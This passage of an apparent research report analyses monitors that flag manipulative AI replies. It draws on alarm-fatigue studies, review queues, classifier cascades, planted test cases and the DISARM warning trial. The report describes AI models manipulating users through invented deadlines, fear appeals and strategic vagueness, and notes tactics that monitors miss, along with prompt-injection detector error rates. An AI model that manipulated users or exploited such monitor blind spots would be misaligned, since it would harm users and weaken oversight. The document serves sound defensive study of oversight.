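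It would help to review more of the conversations that score just below the threshold. Suppose 20 of the 27 misses were among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of those would find about four misses, each representing five. This group would include the health assistant's message to the smoker, which scored 0.64 against a threshold of 0.7. The operator still needs a random sample of the lowest-scoring conversations, because a monitor that fails to detect a tactic, as GPT-5.4 did with strategic vagueness, will give it a low score. If that sample contains no manipulation, the operator can still put an upper limit on the rate of missed cases among low-scoring conversations. For example, if reviewers find none in 3,000 conversations, the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

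### False-alarm rates in different kinds of text

A false-alarm rate measured accurately on one kind of text may not hold for another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to an AI agent in the material it reads. One widely available detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails. It also flagged 30.1% of the harmless records and confirmations that software tools returned to an agent in one benchmark, and 66.9% in another. A company that relied on the email rate would have underestimated the rate in the second benchmark by a factor of more than 50.

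The false-alarm rates of manipulation judges also vary between test sets. When GPT-5.4 was not told what kind of manipulation to look for, it flagged 1% of the harmless replies in the invented-consensus set but, with the same instructions, 27% of those in the commercial-promotion set. When given all ten definitions, it flagged 87% of the harmless replies in the unsafe-code set. Most programs have some flaw that a suspicious reader could object to.

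This variation can make base rates appear to differ when they do not. Suppose the ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 5% for relationship conversations, which are often emotional and one-sided, and caught 90% of the real cases. The corrected rate for relationships would be about 3.5% rather than 8%. Relationships probably do carry more risk than software, since people who write code rarely ask for moral verdicts, but the size of the gap is uncertain. An operator should measure false alarms separately for each service and each main subject, using its own conversations.

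### Agreement between human labellers

All of these measurements depend at some point on people deciding what counts as manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues had three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the study, label 40 replies in each category without knowing how the model had produced them. They measured the labelers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

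| Category | Kappa | Majority verdicts that matched the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Invented consensus | 0.97 | 40 of 40 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.93 | 36 of 40 |
| Strategic vagueness | 0.59 | 40 of 40 |
| Unsafe code | 0.47 | 35 of 40 |

Higher agreement among the labellers did not always mean higher accuracy. They agreed almost completely on emotional manipulation, yet their majority contradicted the intended label in four cases. They disagreed more often on vagueness, but the majority was right every time. A review team that measures only agreement among its members could therefore miss shared errors.

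Reviewers would probably agree less often on real flags than these figures suggest. The labellers had a definition of the one tactic to look for, the manipulation was blatant, and half the replies contained it. None of their cases was as difficult as the message that frightened a smoker away from buying cigarettes. Sharma and colleagues used a single human labeller, so their study can't show whether two people would rate the same conversation alike.

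Human errors also distort estimates of rare events. Suppose a careful labeller reads 100,000 conversations, 100 of them manipulative, and wrongly calls 2% of the harmless ones manipulative. The labeller would make about 2,000 such errors, or 20 for every manipulative conversation. Many detector test sets would treat these labels as correct. An operator estimating a base rate near 0.1% therefore needs several independent readers for every conversation that the first reader calls manipulative, and a written rule for cases like the smoker's, where they would otherwise disagree.

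### Manipulative cues and their effect on people

A monitor that recognised every manipulative phrase might still be poor at finding harm. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with an AI model, or read one-sided information cards. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. For another, they gave it the same goal but did not tell it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive or invent facts. Afterwards they measured changes in belief and asked participants to act, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

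For the policy conversations, another AI model checked each reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Participants in both groups changed their beliefs more than people who read the cards, but there was no significant difference between the two groups.

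The hidden goal may explain this, because both versions of the model argued for one side over at least five exchanges, which may have caused most of the persuasion. The experiment also measured persuasion of any kind, so it can't distinguish people the model manipulated from people it convinced with good arguments. Explicit instructions to manipulate did increase some changes of belief in the investment and supplement conversations, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. They conclude that the frequency of manipulative behaviour does not consistently predict its success, and recommend measuring the two separately.

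Results for participants in India also differed from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the same reply may do more harm in one country than in another. Simulated users would be a poor way to measure this difference, because the model used manipulative cues more often in synthetic conversations than with real people.

A high count of cues is therefore weak evidence of serious harm. A reply with three appeals to fear about a restaurant is less urgent than one with a single lie about a pension. Measuring harm directly is difficult because a monitor seldom has data on what people do after the conversation. Users' ratings would not solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and also to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.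 Their ratings were clearly lower only when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

The most practical answer is to give each flag two scores. The first would record whether the reply uses a manipulative technique, which a reviewer can check against the text. The second would record how much the user could lose, based on the subject, the decision at hand and any sign that the user is vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more vulnerable users more often had potential for harm and more often showed signs that harm had occurred, which is some reason to include vulnerability. The operator could then set a lower threshold for technique where the possible loss is larger. For example, a reply that invents a midnight deadline for moving someone's savings would reach a reviewer on weaker evidence than one that invents the same deadline for a restaurant booking.

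## Trials of changes to alarms and warnings

An operator who cannot reduce a monitor's errors can still change which flags reach reviewers, in what order and with what explanation. Hospitals have made many such changes to bedside alarms and usually had fewer alarms afterwards. Few hospitals checked whether nurses then responded better to true alarms, or whether patients came to harm because an alarm did not sound.

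### Wider limits, short delays and fresh electrodes

Paine and colleagues' *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics* covered research up to April 2015 and found only eight studies that tested a way to reduce alarms. Each took place in a single hospital, and only two used random assignment. None of the eight reported how quickly or how often nurses responded.

| Change | Design | Alarms afterwards | Harm or missed events |
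|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery room: oxygen alarm at 85% instead of 90% | Randomised | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute more common (6% against 2%) |
| Cardiac unit: disposable electrode wires | Randomised by group | 29% fewer alarms for lost signals | No adverse outcomes |
| Cardiac units: new electrodes every day | Before and after | 46% fewer | Not reported |
| Cardiac unit: wider limits and new priorities | Before and after | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
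| Intermediate-care unit: wider limits and new priorities | Before and after | 43% fewer | Not reported |
| Intermediate-care unit: alarms sent to pagers after a delay | Trend over time | Downward trend | Not reported |
| Children's ward: wider limits, delays, daily electrodes, earlier end to monitoring | Trend over time | 40 per patient per day, down from 180 | No missed sudden deterioration |
| Adult ward: oxygen monitoring for everyone, with wide limits and delays | Before and after, with comparison wards | 4 per patient per day, earlier rate unknown | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |

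The recovery-room trial is the most informative because it changed one setting, assigned patients at random and counted harm. Staff had far fewer alarms, but truly low oxygen lasting more than a minute was three times as common. Any gain in staff attention was too small to make up for the later warnings. Raising a manipulation monitor's threshold carries the same risk, because it also removes some true flags.

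The recovery-room researchers also calculated the effect of keeping the 90% limit and delaying the alarm by 15 seconds. The delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did, but staff would have learned later of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

Delays work because many alarms end by themselves. According to *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 94% of one unit's oxygen alarms were lower-priority, and two-thirds of those stopped before anyone silenced them. The monitor did not record whether a nurse had helped the baby in the meantime. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, cite research in which a delay before notifying staff cut false alarms by 25% to 67%.

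A manipulation monitor could use a similar delay by waiting for a second high-scoring reply before raising a flag. That would remove many isolated false alarms, but it would leave the bank's customer unprotected if she moved her savings after the first mention of a midnight deadline.

Fresh electrodes and better wires avoid this trade-off because they improve the signal without changing the limits. The two studies of electrodes or wires that checked for harm found none, whereas the safety results for wider limits and delays were mixed. The nearest equivalent for a manipulation monitor is better input. A monitor with access to the bank's list of current offers can distinguish a real deadline from an invented one, which may reduce both false alarms and misses.

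The favourable results on the two wards call for more caution. On the children's ward, staff made several changes at once, and sudden deterioration is rare enough that they could have missed no cases during a short study by luck. On the adult ward, the hospital extended monitoring to every patient, so the extra monitoring may have prevented the emergencies regardless of the alarm settings.

### Fewer alarms without evidence of safer care

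Newer research has the same weakness. In *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026) reviewed nine studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found no large randomised trial across several hospitals. They list "safer patient monitoring" among their main findings, but warn that the studies rarely assessed what happened to patients and do not demonstrate safer care. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found varied benefits and little direct evidence on how well staff watched their patients.

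Adjusting alarm settings to suit patients has had inconsistent effects, even on the number of alarms. In one study in the review by Ferreira and colleagues, a children's unit adjusted its limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% and had up to 43% fewer nonactionable alarms. In another, alarms became more frequent after nurses set limits for individual patients. A nurse who knows the patient may have good reason to tighten a limit, so the increase is not necessarily a failure. A meta-analysis that the reviewers cite found only a small overall effect on alarm frequency.

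The total number of alarms can also fall for reasons that have little to do with better settings. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*) changed 17 default settings in a 20-bed intensive-care unit and retrained its nurses. Alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day. About 27 of the roughly 29 fewer alarms came from eight alarm types that the unit had switched off, mostly for extra or irregular heartbeats. Oxygen alarms rose slightly, from 9.6 to 10.0, although the monitors now averaged readings over ten seconds so that brief dips would not set them off.

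Switching off an alarm that nobody acts on is sensible, but the total number of alarms would have fallen just as much if the unit had switched off an important one. Sowan and colleagues did not measure response times or missed events. They surveyed the nurses before and after the changes, and the 24 who answered both times had barely changed their opinions of the alarms. The second survey followed the training, which ended about two weeks after the settings changed, so trust may have had little time to recover. The remaining 59 alarms per patient per day may also have been too many.

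*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on responses. The researchers observed 60 nurses in an intensive-care unit in Iran for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a series of workshops on electrodes, delays and alarm limits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
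| True alarms, including equipment faults | 142 | 267 |
| PPV | 20% | 51% |
| Alarms answered by a nurse | 299 (43%) | 324 (62%) |
| Alarms answered by nobody | 298 (43%) | 175 (34%) |

The share of alarms that nurses answered rose by 19 percentage points, mainly because there were fewer alarms in total and partly because nurses answered some that assistants and other staff had dealt with before. The number they answered rose by only 25. The higher share is consistent with people responding more when more alarms are true, but the study had no comparison group. True alarms nearly doubled, which suggests that the patients or their condition differed between the two periods. Yousefinya and colleagues did not report responses to true and false alarms separately, so nurses may have become better at answering true ones, or may simply have kept answering about three alarms an hour.

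Nurses can also respond faster without a large fall in alarms. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) tested a laminated card, placed under each monitor, that listed the checks to make. Nurses in one Turkish intensive-care unit used the card for 15 days, while three other units carried on as usual. In the unit with the card, the average response time to a medium-priority alarm fell from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds, and repeated alarms of that type fell by about a tenth. Across alarm types, responses were 15% to 23% faster.

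The comparison is weak, because only one unit had the card and its nurses knew that researchers were watching. It is also odd that the other units' average number of repeated alarms and its spread were identical to two decimal places in two separate 24-hour observations. Topçu and colleagues did not count missed events, and no high-priority alarm sounded in the comparison units, so the trial provides little evidence about the most important alarms.

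### Better algorithms

Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*, tested whether more accurate software could reduce false alarms without hiding true ones. The team, who worked for GE, compared two of the company's algorithms on the heart recordings from the San Francisco units that Drew and colleagues had studied. The 2012 algorithm raised 66% fewer false alarms than the 2003 version that the hospital had used, and it missed no additional true events.

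The 66% reduction excludes 24 patients whose false alarms the team attributed to the hospital's settings or the patient's condition. Those patients accounted for 81% of all false alarms, so if the new algorithm made no difference to them, the total would fall by only about 12%. Twenty of the 24 had pacemakers, and staff in the original study had not selected pacemaker mode for most patients with pacemakers. Selecting that mode might therefore have reduced false alarms more than nine years of engineering did. An operator should likewise check what information and instructions a manipulation monitor receives before paying for a better one.

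*Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a review of 69 publications, concludes that most research on software has aimed at technically false alarms. It recommends more work on alarms that are correct but need no action. Both kinds waste the same amount of a nurse's or reviewer's time.

### Graded alarms

With a single threshold, for example 0.7, the reviewer gets the same flag for a score of 0.71 as for 0.99. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, shows how probable the event is, for instance with amber for possible and red for likely.

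*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) introduced alarms that show how likely a signal is. Volunteers did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitor indicated the likelihood of a signal by colour or in synthetic speech. This graded information helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily demand more of it.

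The monitor with a d′ of 3 from the earlier examples shows how grading flags could help a review team. At a threshold of 2.50, it raises 689 flags per 100,000 conversations, of which 69 are true. It could mark flags that score above 3.39 red and the rest amber.

| Flag | Number of flags | True flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| Amber | 619 | 34 | 5.5% |
| All | 689 | 69 | 10% |

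At ten minutes a flag, a reviewer who starts with the red flags finds half of the true flags in about 12 hours. Reading the whole queue takes about 115 hours. A team that has that much time and reads every flag properly finds the same true flags with or without the colours, so the colours help only when reviewers are short of time or trust the flags too little to read them all properly.

The colours can also do harm, because reviewers may come to treat amber as "probably nothing" and stop reading it. The threshold would then be 3.39 in practice, though the operator would believe it was 2.50. Half of the hits would go unread, and the monitor's test results would not change.

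Later experiments mostly favour graded alarms. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary two-state ones while participants also did other work. With likelihood alarms, people trusted the system more, complied with it more and did better at both tasks. When participants could check the raw data, they handled alarms more accurately with either system, but only those with the two-state alarm did worse on their other work as a result. *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004) found that drivers with graded warnings kept a larger safety margin and reacted inappropriately to fewer nuisance warnings than drivers with a single-stage warning.

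The exception is the flight experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, who found no benefit from three levels of alert over two. Their pilots could see the traffic for themselves and most alerts were true, so an extra level was less useful. Flag reviewers have neither advantage, so their situation is closer to that of participants in the experiments where graded alerts helped.

Wording matters as well as the number of levels. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students used a system that could be wrong and had the option to look again. Those with the system most prone to false alarms looked again more often when the task was called cancer screening than when it was called tissue categorisation.

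A label that states a probability also has to be accurate. Fernandes and colleagues designed software that labels each hospital alarm with the chance that it is false, based on the sensor's battery, the age of its electrodes and whether the patient has moved. The software gives each sign the same weight, which is a guess rather than a measurement, and the researchers tested it only in a simulation with four patients and no clinicians. If flags labeled "80% likely to be false" are actually false only half the time, reviewers will learn to dismiss true flags.

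### Second-stage checking

Unlike a grade, which helps reviewers choose among flags, a second check removes some flags before anyone sees them. Typically, a cheap classifier screens every conversation, and a stronger, more expensive model checks the ones it flags. Reviewers see only the conversations that both have flagged.

Suppose each check has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a hit rate of 90%. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless conversations that pass both is:

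0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

The hit rates multiply too, so the pair catches 81% of manipulative conversations instead of 90%. In 100,000 conversations with 100 manipulative ones, the second check cuts the false flags from 9,990 to 999 and the true flags from 90 to 81. The PPV rises from 0.9% to 7.5%. The stronger model reads only about 10,000 conversations, so it can cost roughly ten times as much per conversation as a model that reads all of them, for the same total cost.

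Independence is a generous assumption. A harmless conversation that fools the first check usually does so for a reason, such as an urgent tone or a novelist's seduction scene, and the same feature may fool the second. If φ is the correlation between the two checks' verdicts on harmless conversations, the share that both flag is:

0.01 + 0.09φ

The next table applies the same correlation to the manipulative conversations as well.

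| Correlation (φ) | Harmless conversations that pass both | False flags | True flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 999 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 2,797 | 83 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5,495 | 86 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 9,990 | 90 | 0.9% |

If two checks each have a 10% false-alarm rate, a correlation of 0.2 between them nearly triples the share of harmless conversations that set off both, compared with independent checks. Two checks can be correlated even if neither copies the other's mistakes. Suppose half of the harmless traffic is emotional and sets off each check 19% of the time, while the other half is dull and sets off each 1% of the time. Each check still averages 10%, but because both go off more often on emotional conversations, 1.8% of all harmless conversations set off both, almost twice the 1% expected from independent checks. The judges that Srivastav and colleagues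 tested varied at least this much between kinds of text.

Asking the same model twice is therefore unlikely to help much. The second check adds more if it uses different evidence, such as the operator's instructions, the rest of the conversation or a list of the bank's real deadlines. An operator can measure the benefit by running the second check on harmless conversations that the first has flagged. The second check's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic will look much better, but it is a much less useful measure of that benefit.

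The first threshold should be lenient, because the second check is applied only to cases that the first one passes on. In the study of Claude conversations, the small model's screening removed 11.7% of the cases that the larger model would have rated as moderate or severe.

Such cascades are already used against other harms. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one that detects attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more computation. The cascade and other improvements cut computation to a fortieth of the company's baseline, and the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Refusal is automatic, though, so the result does not show how human reviewers behave when they receive fewer, more accurate flags.

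### Planted test cases

Airports use planted cases to find out whether baggage screeners are still paying attention. In threat image projection, software adds the X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener marks or clears the bag, the software reveals the fake, so screeners learn at once when they have missed one. They also see threats more often than real ones occur.

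Researchers can use the records to measure vigilance during ordinary work. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, analysed four months of them and found that screeners detected fewer planted threats in longer shifts with many bags a minute. The decline appeared within the first ten minutes of these shifts. Every screener in the study was shown planted threats, so its data cannot show whether the threats themselves made anyone more vigilant.

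In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tested several ways to stop people from missing rare targets in a laboratory task. Most failed, but brief retraining periods with common targets and full feedback worked. Participants then kept to a more suitable threshold through later periods when targets were rare and they had no feedback. This suggests giving reviewers a short burst of test cases, perhaps at the start of a shift, as well as scattering a few through the queue.

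Adding 86 known cases of manipulation to the queue of 689 flags would raise the share of manipulative conversations from 10% to 20% and require a moderate amount of extra reading, about 14 hours. The team could also use these cases to measure its performance. If reviewers dismissed 17 of the 86, their true miss rate for cases like these would probably lie between 13% and 29%.

That estimate holds only if the planted cases resemble real ones. Reviewers may soon recognise invented conversations by their style, then read those carefully and skim the rest. Real cases that the team confirmed months earlier, with the names and details changed, would be harder to recognise as tests. But a team that has never caught strategic vagueness will have no old cases of it to plant. The software also has to reveal that a case is planted before the reviewer warns a customer or closes an account.

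### Warnings to users in the DISARM trial

An operator can also bypass reviewers and warn the user. In the DISARM trial, Smith and colleagues randomly assigned 488 people to chat with a manipulative adviser with or without disclosures of its tactics. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's harmful objective without disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction.

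The disclosures began after the adviser's third reply, with a short tutorial and a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. After that, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open the tag to see the suspect phrase and an explanation. Pilot volunteers had neglected a crowded side panel, so the researchers replaced it with a summary that stayed folded in a corner until the user opened it. Because the researchers tested all the parts together, nobody knows whether the tags, the explanations or the opening notice had the most effect.

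Fewer than 5% of messages from users who received warnings challenged the adviser's intentions, and about 40% showed no resistance at all. These figures appear to include messages sent before the first warning, so resistance afterwards was probably more common. Even so, the warnings seem to have protected people largely by changing how much weight they gave the advice. Warned users rated their trust in the adviser's good intentions at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 without warnings.

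These warnings displayed the tactic that the adviser had planned before writing each reply, not the output of a detector. A real monitor could not see that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried a language model as a classifier on 100 replies. Its agreement with two human labellers was close to chance (kappa 0.01 to 0.11), and the two humans agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49). A version that relied on a detector would therefore miss some tactics and tag some honest replies.

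The trial cannot show what those false tags would do, because every adviser in it was manipulative. A participant who became suspicious of everything would have scored as well as one who recognised each trick. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to give some people an honest adviser and false warnings, then measure how much good advice they reject.

Whether false warnings weaken honest advice matters a great deal at a low PPV. If 10% of warnings were correct, nine users would receive a false warning for every one who received a true one. If a false warning also took 12 points off the influence of honest advice, good advice would lose as much influence over each of those nine users as bad advice lost over the tenth. That might be acceptable if the true warning reaches someone about to hand over her savings, but not if the false ones reach people who are being told to see a doctor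 tonight.

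## Calculating a threshold when false alarms reduce attention

The textbook rule gives the best threshold when reviewers act on every true flag. If they respond less often when their queue is long or mostly false alarms, the best threshold is higher. How much higher depends on how quickly their response rate falls, which researchers do not appear to have measured for manipulation flags. The calculations below therefore assume how the response rate falls and derive the threshold from that.

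### The monitor and the reviewer as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated monitor and the person it alerts as a single detection system. In their model, which was meant for places such as flight decks and power station control rooms, the person looks at the data after an alert and confirms or rejects the alert. They showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the monitor the best balance of hits and false alarms, is not the best one for the monitor and the person together. They also showed that designers could gain a lot by taking the person's workload into account.

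As Wickens and Colcombe summarise the analysis, a person with a monitor may do better than the person alone only when the monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly low. That comparison matters less for manipulation, because nobody could read 100,000 conversations without a monitor. A full-time reviewer who picked conversations at random and spent ten minutes on each would read about 240 a week and find a manipulative one roughly once a month.

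The model also allows the person's errors to be partly correlated with the monitor's. If each has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and their evidence is combined perfectly, together they reach a d′ of 2.8 when their errors are independent, 2.3 when the correlation is 0.5, and only 2 when they always make the same errors. Elvers and Elrif (1997) found the same pattern in an experiment, reported in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. The pair became less sensitive as the person and the alarm relied more on the same information, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. A reviewer who reads only the text the monitor has already scored is in a similar position. Like a second automated check, the reviewer adds more by using evidence the monitor lacks.

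### When a longer queue lowers the catch rate

The next two rules are new calculations rather than published results. Suppose the monitor sends reviewers its n highest-scoring conversations, of which T are manipulative. If reviewers recognise and act on a share r of those T (their catch rate), they catch r × T manipulative conversations.

Now add one more flag, which has a probability p of being true. Reviewers gain r × p on average from the new flag. But if the longer queue lowers their catch rate, they also lose some of the T true flags they already had. Writing r′(n) for the change in the catch rate per extra flag, that loss is −r′(n) × T. The extra flag helps only if the gain is larger than the loss, which rearranges to:

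p > PPV × (−n r′(n) / r(n))

The factor in brackets is an elasticity, the percentage by which the catch rate falls when the queue grows by 1%. If it is 0, reviewers never tire and every extra flag helps. If it is 1, an extra flag helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average flag in the queue, and none would be, because the flags left over have the lowest scores.

For example, take the monitor with a d′ of 3 and a base rate of 0.1%, so that 100 of 100,000 conversations are manipulative. Its 200 highest-scoring conversations include 51 manipulative ones, and its top 400 include 61. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the manipulative conversations in a queue of 200 but only 65% in a queue of 400, an elasticity of about 0.3. They would catch 41 manipulative conversations from the shorter queue and 40 from the longer one, despite doing twice the work.

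Even a small loss of reviewer attention can make the textbook threshold of 2.50 too low. The PPV at that threshold is 10%, and a conversation that just reaches it has a 2% chance of being manipulative. The queue is therefore too long if the elasticity is above about 0.2, as it would be if a 10% longer queue lowered the catch rate from 80% to just below 78.4%, a change few managers would notice.

This rule counts only the manipulation caught. To include the reviewers' time, let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss and E the elasticity. An extra flag is then worth sending if:

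p > (C_FA + C_miss × r × E × PPV) / (C_FA + C_miss × r)

This is the textbook rule when the catch rate is 100% and the elasticity is 0. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the catch rate is 80% and the elasticity is 0.3, the required probability at the 2.50 threshold is 5.4%, compared with 2% under the textbook rule.

### When reviewers match the share of true flags

Distrust can lower the catch rate even if the queue is short. In the laboratory, many people responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If reviewers did the same without being able to tell true flags from false ones, their catch rate would equal the PPV, which is T / n. The number caught would be:

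T × (T / n) = T² / n

An extra flag with probability p increases T² by a proportion of about 2p / T and n by a proportion of 1 / n. The number caught rises only if the first proportion is larger, so the operator should stop when:

p = PPV / 2

The table applies this to the same monitor.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless mean | Flags | True flags | PPV | Manipulative conversations caught |
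|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.72 | 4,370 | 90 | 2% | 2 |
| 2.50 | 689 | 69 | 10% | 7 |
| 2.88 | 255 | 55 | 22% | 12 |
| 3.39 | 70 | 35 | 50% | 17 |
| 3.50 | 54 | 31 | 57% | 18 |
| 4.00 | 19 | 16 | 83% | 13 |

At the textbook threshold, the monitor flags 69% of the manipulative conversations and reviewers catch about 7%. The best threshold is 3.50, where the monitor flags 31% and reviewers catch about 18%. Reviewers catch about 17% at any threshold from 3.3 to 3.7, so the operator doesn't need to find the best one exactly. Counting the reviewers' time at the 50 to 1 ratio would raise the best threshold by only about 0.03.

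Reviewers catch more than twice as many manipulative conversations at 3.50, but the number that escape falls only from 93 to 82. If reviewers read every flag at the 2.50 threshold and recognised every manipulative conversation, they would catch 69. An operator should therefore try to improve the reviewers' response before raising the threshold to compensate for it. The assumption is pessimistic for reviewers who can open and read a conversation. In the chemical plant experiments, participants who had time to check alarms handled almost all of them correctly, even at a PPV of 10%.

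A better monitor would help much more than a better threshold. With each monitor set at its best threshold, the same matching reviewers would catch about 53 of the 100 with a d′ of 4, but only about one with a d′ of 1.9, the approximate value for GPT-5.4 when it had no description of the tactic to look for.

The rule sometimes favours a lower threshold. In the flight experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, where a lower threshold improved the pilots' performance, conflicts were common. With the simple two-state alert, the higher threshold gave 36 true alerts and 10 false ones for every 80 aircraft, and the lower one gave 42 true and 16 false. Of the 12 additional alerts, 50% were true, which is above 39%, half of the original PPV of 78%. Even pilots who matched their response rate to the PPV would therefore have caught more conflicts with the lower threshold.

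### Similar calculations for weather warnings

Researchers have made this kind of calculation for public warnings since at least the 1980s. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté‐Cornell (1986) proposed a method for choosing a warning system's settings when people's response depends on their memory of earlier alerts. The method also accounts for the tradeoff between false alerts and lead time, since an earlier warning gives people longer to act but is more likely to be wrong.

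The closest precedent for the matching rule is *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004). In the standard analysis, which resembles the textbook rule, a 1% chance of a storm is enough for a warning if precautions cost 1% of the loss they would prevent. Roulston and Smith instead assumed that fewer people comply when the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. In their simplest case, the share who comply equals the warning threshold, so 30% of people comply if the threshold is 30%. If precautions are very cheap and every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold is about 58%.

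That figure depends heavily on the assumed response. If compliance equalled the PPV instead, the best threshold in the same example would be 33%. The PPV is higher than the threshold because most warnings have a probability well above the minimum. People would therefore comply more readily, and the forecaster could warn at a lower probability.

Roulston and Smith also varied how tolerant users were of false alarms. When precautions cost 1% of the loss, raising the threshold cut the total expected cost by more than half in the most favourable case, where confident forecasts were common and users were only slightly intolerant of false alarms. It saved less than 5% when confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant, because such users act only on near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can seldom give. Manipulation monitors may be closer to this unfavourable case, since a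 weak monitor rarely assigns a high probability to a rare event.

They describe the relation between threshold and compliance as poorly understood. They also note that people influence each other's decisions, for example when residents see whether their neighbours are evacuating. Reviewers in one office may likewise copy a respected colleague who dismisses flags quickly, and the team's catch rate could then fall suddenly rather than gradually.

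### A steady reviewer with a fixed capacity

Some reviewers may read every flag equally well until they run out of time. In that case, the operator should send them the highest-scoring conversations up to their capacity, however low the PPV. The textbook threshold still sets a lower limit, because a flag below it is not worth the time it takes to review.

Suppose the team can examine 250 flags a week, about 42 hours' work at ten minutes each. At the textbook threshold it would receive 689. If reviewers opened these in random order and stopped at 250, they would find about 25 manipulative conversations. Raising the threshold so that they received only the 250 highest-scoring flags would increase that to about 55. It would not help if they already read flags in order of score, since they would read the same 250.

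A ranked list can also help reviewers who have given up on alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University who look for outbreaks and errors in up to five million data points a day. An earlier system produced tens of thousands of alerts daily, and when an alert turned out to be uninteresting, the reviewers could not tell whether it was a quiet day or the threshold was wrong. They abandoned the system and searched the data by hand, guided partly by the news.

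The researchers replaced the alerts with a list ranked by how far each data point departed from expectation. Over three months, reviewers' speed increased 54-fold compared with a system in which they were already searching by hand. The new interface differed in other ways too, so ranking alone may not explain the whole gain. Reviewers could also decide when to stop reading, which amounts to choosing their own threshold, so the manager of a manipulation-monitoring team would want to record where each reviewer stops.

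### Simulated reviewers who tire

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI coding agents. A software guard gives each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a folder, a risk score from 0 to 100, then either lets the action run or escalates it to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, most of them deliberately difficult, and judged that 83 needed approval or should be blocked. Escalating almost everything scored best when the most dangerous misses counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer was assumed never to tire.

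Turan then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

| Capacity, in reviews | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
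| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The study involved no real reviewers, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The work shows that more oversight can let more dangerous actions through if reviewers tire in this way, but it provides no evidence that they do. Keeping routine actions out of the queue would also make it harder for someone to deliberately overload reviewers.

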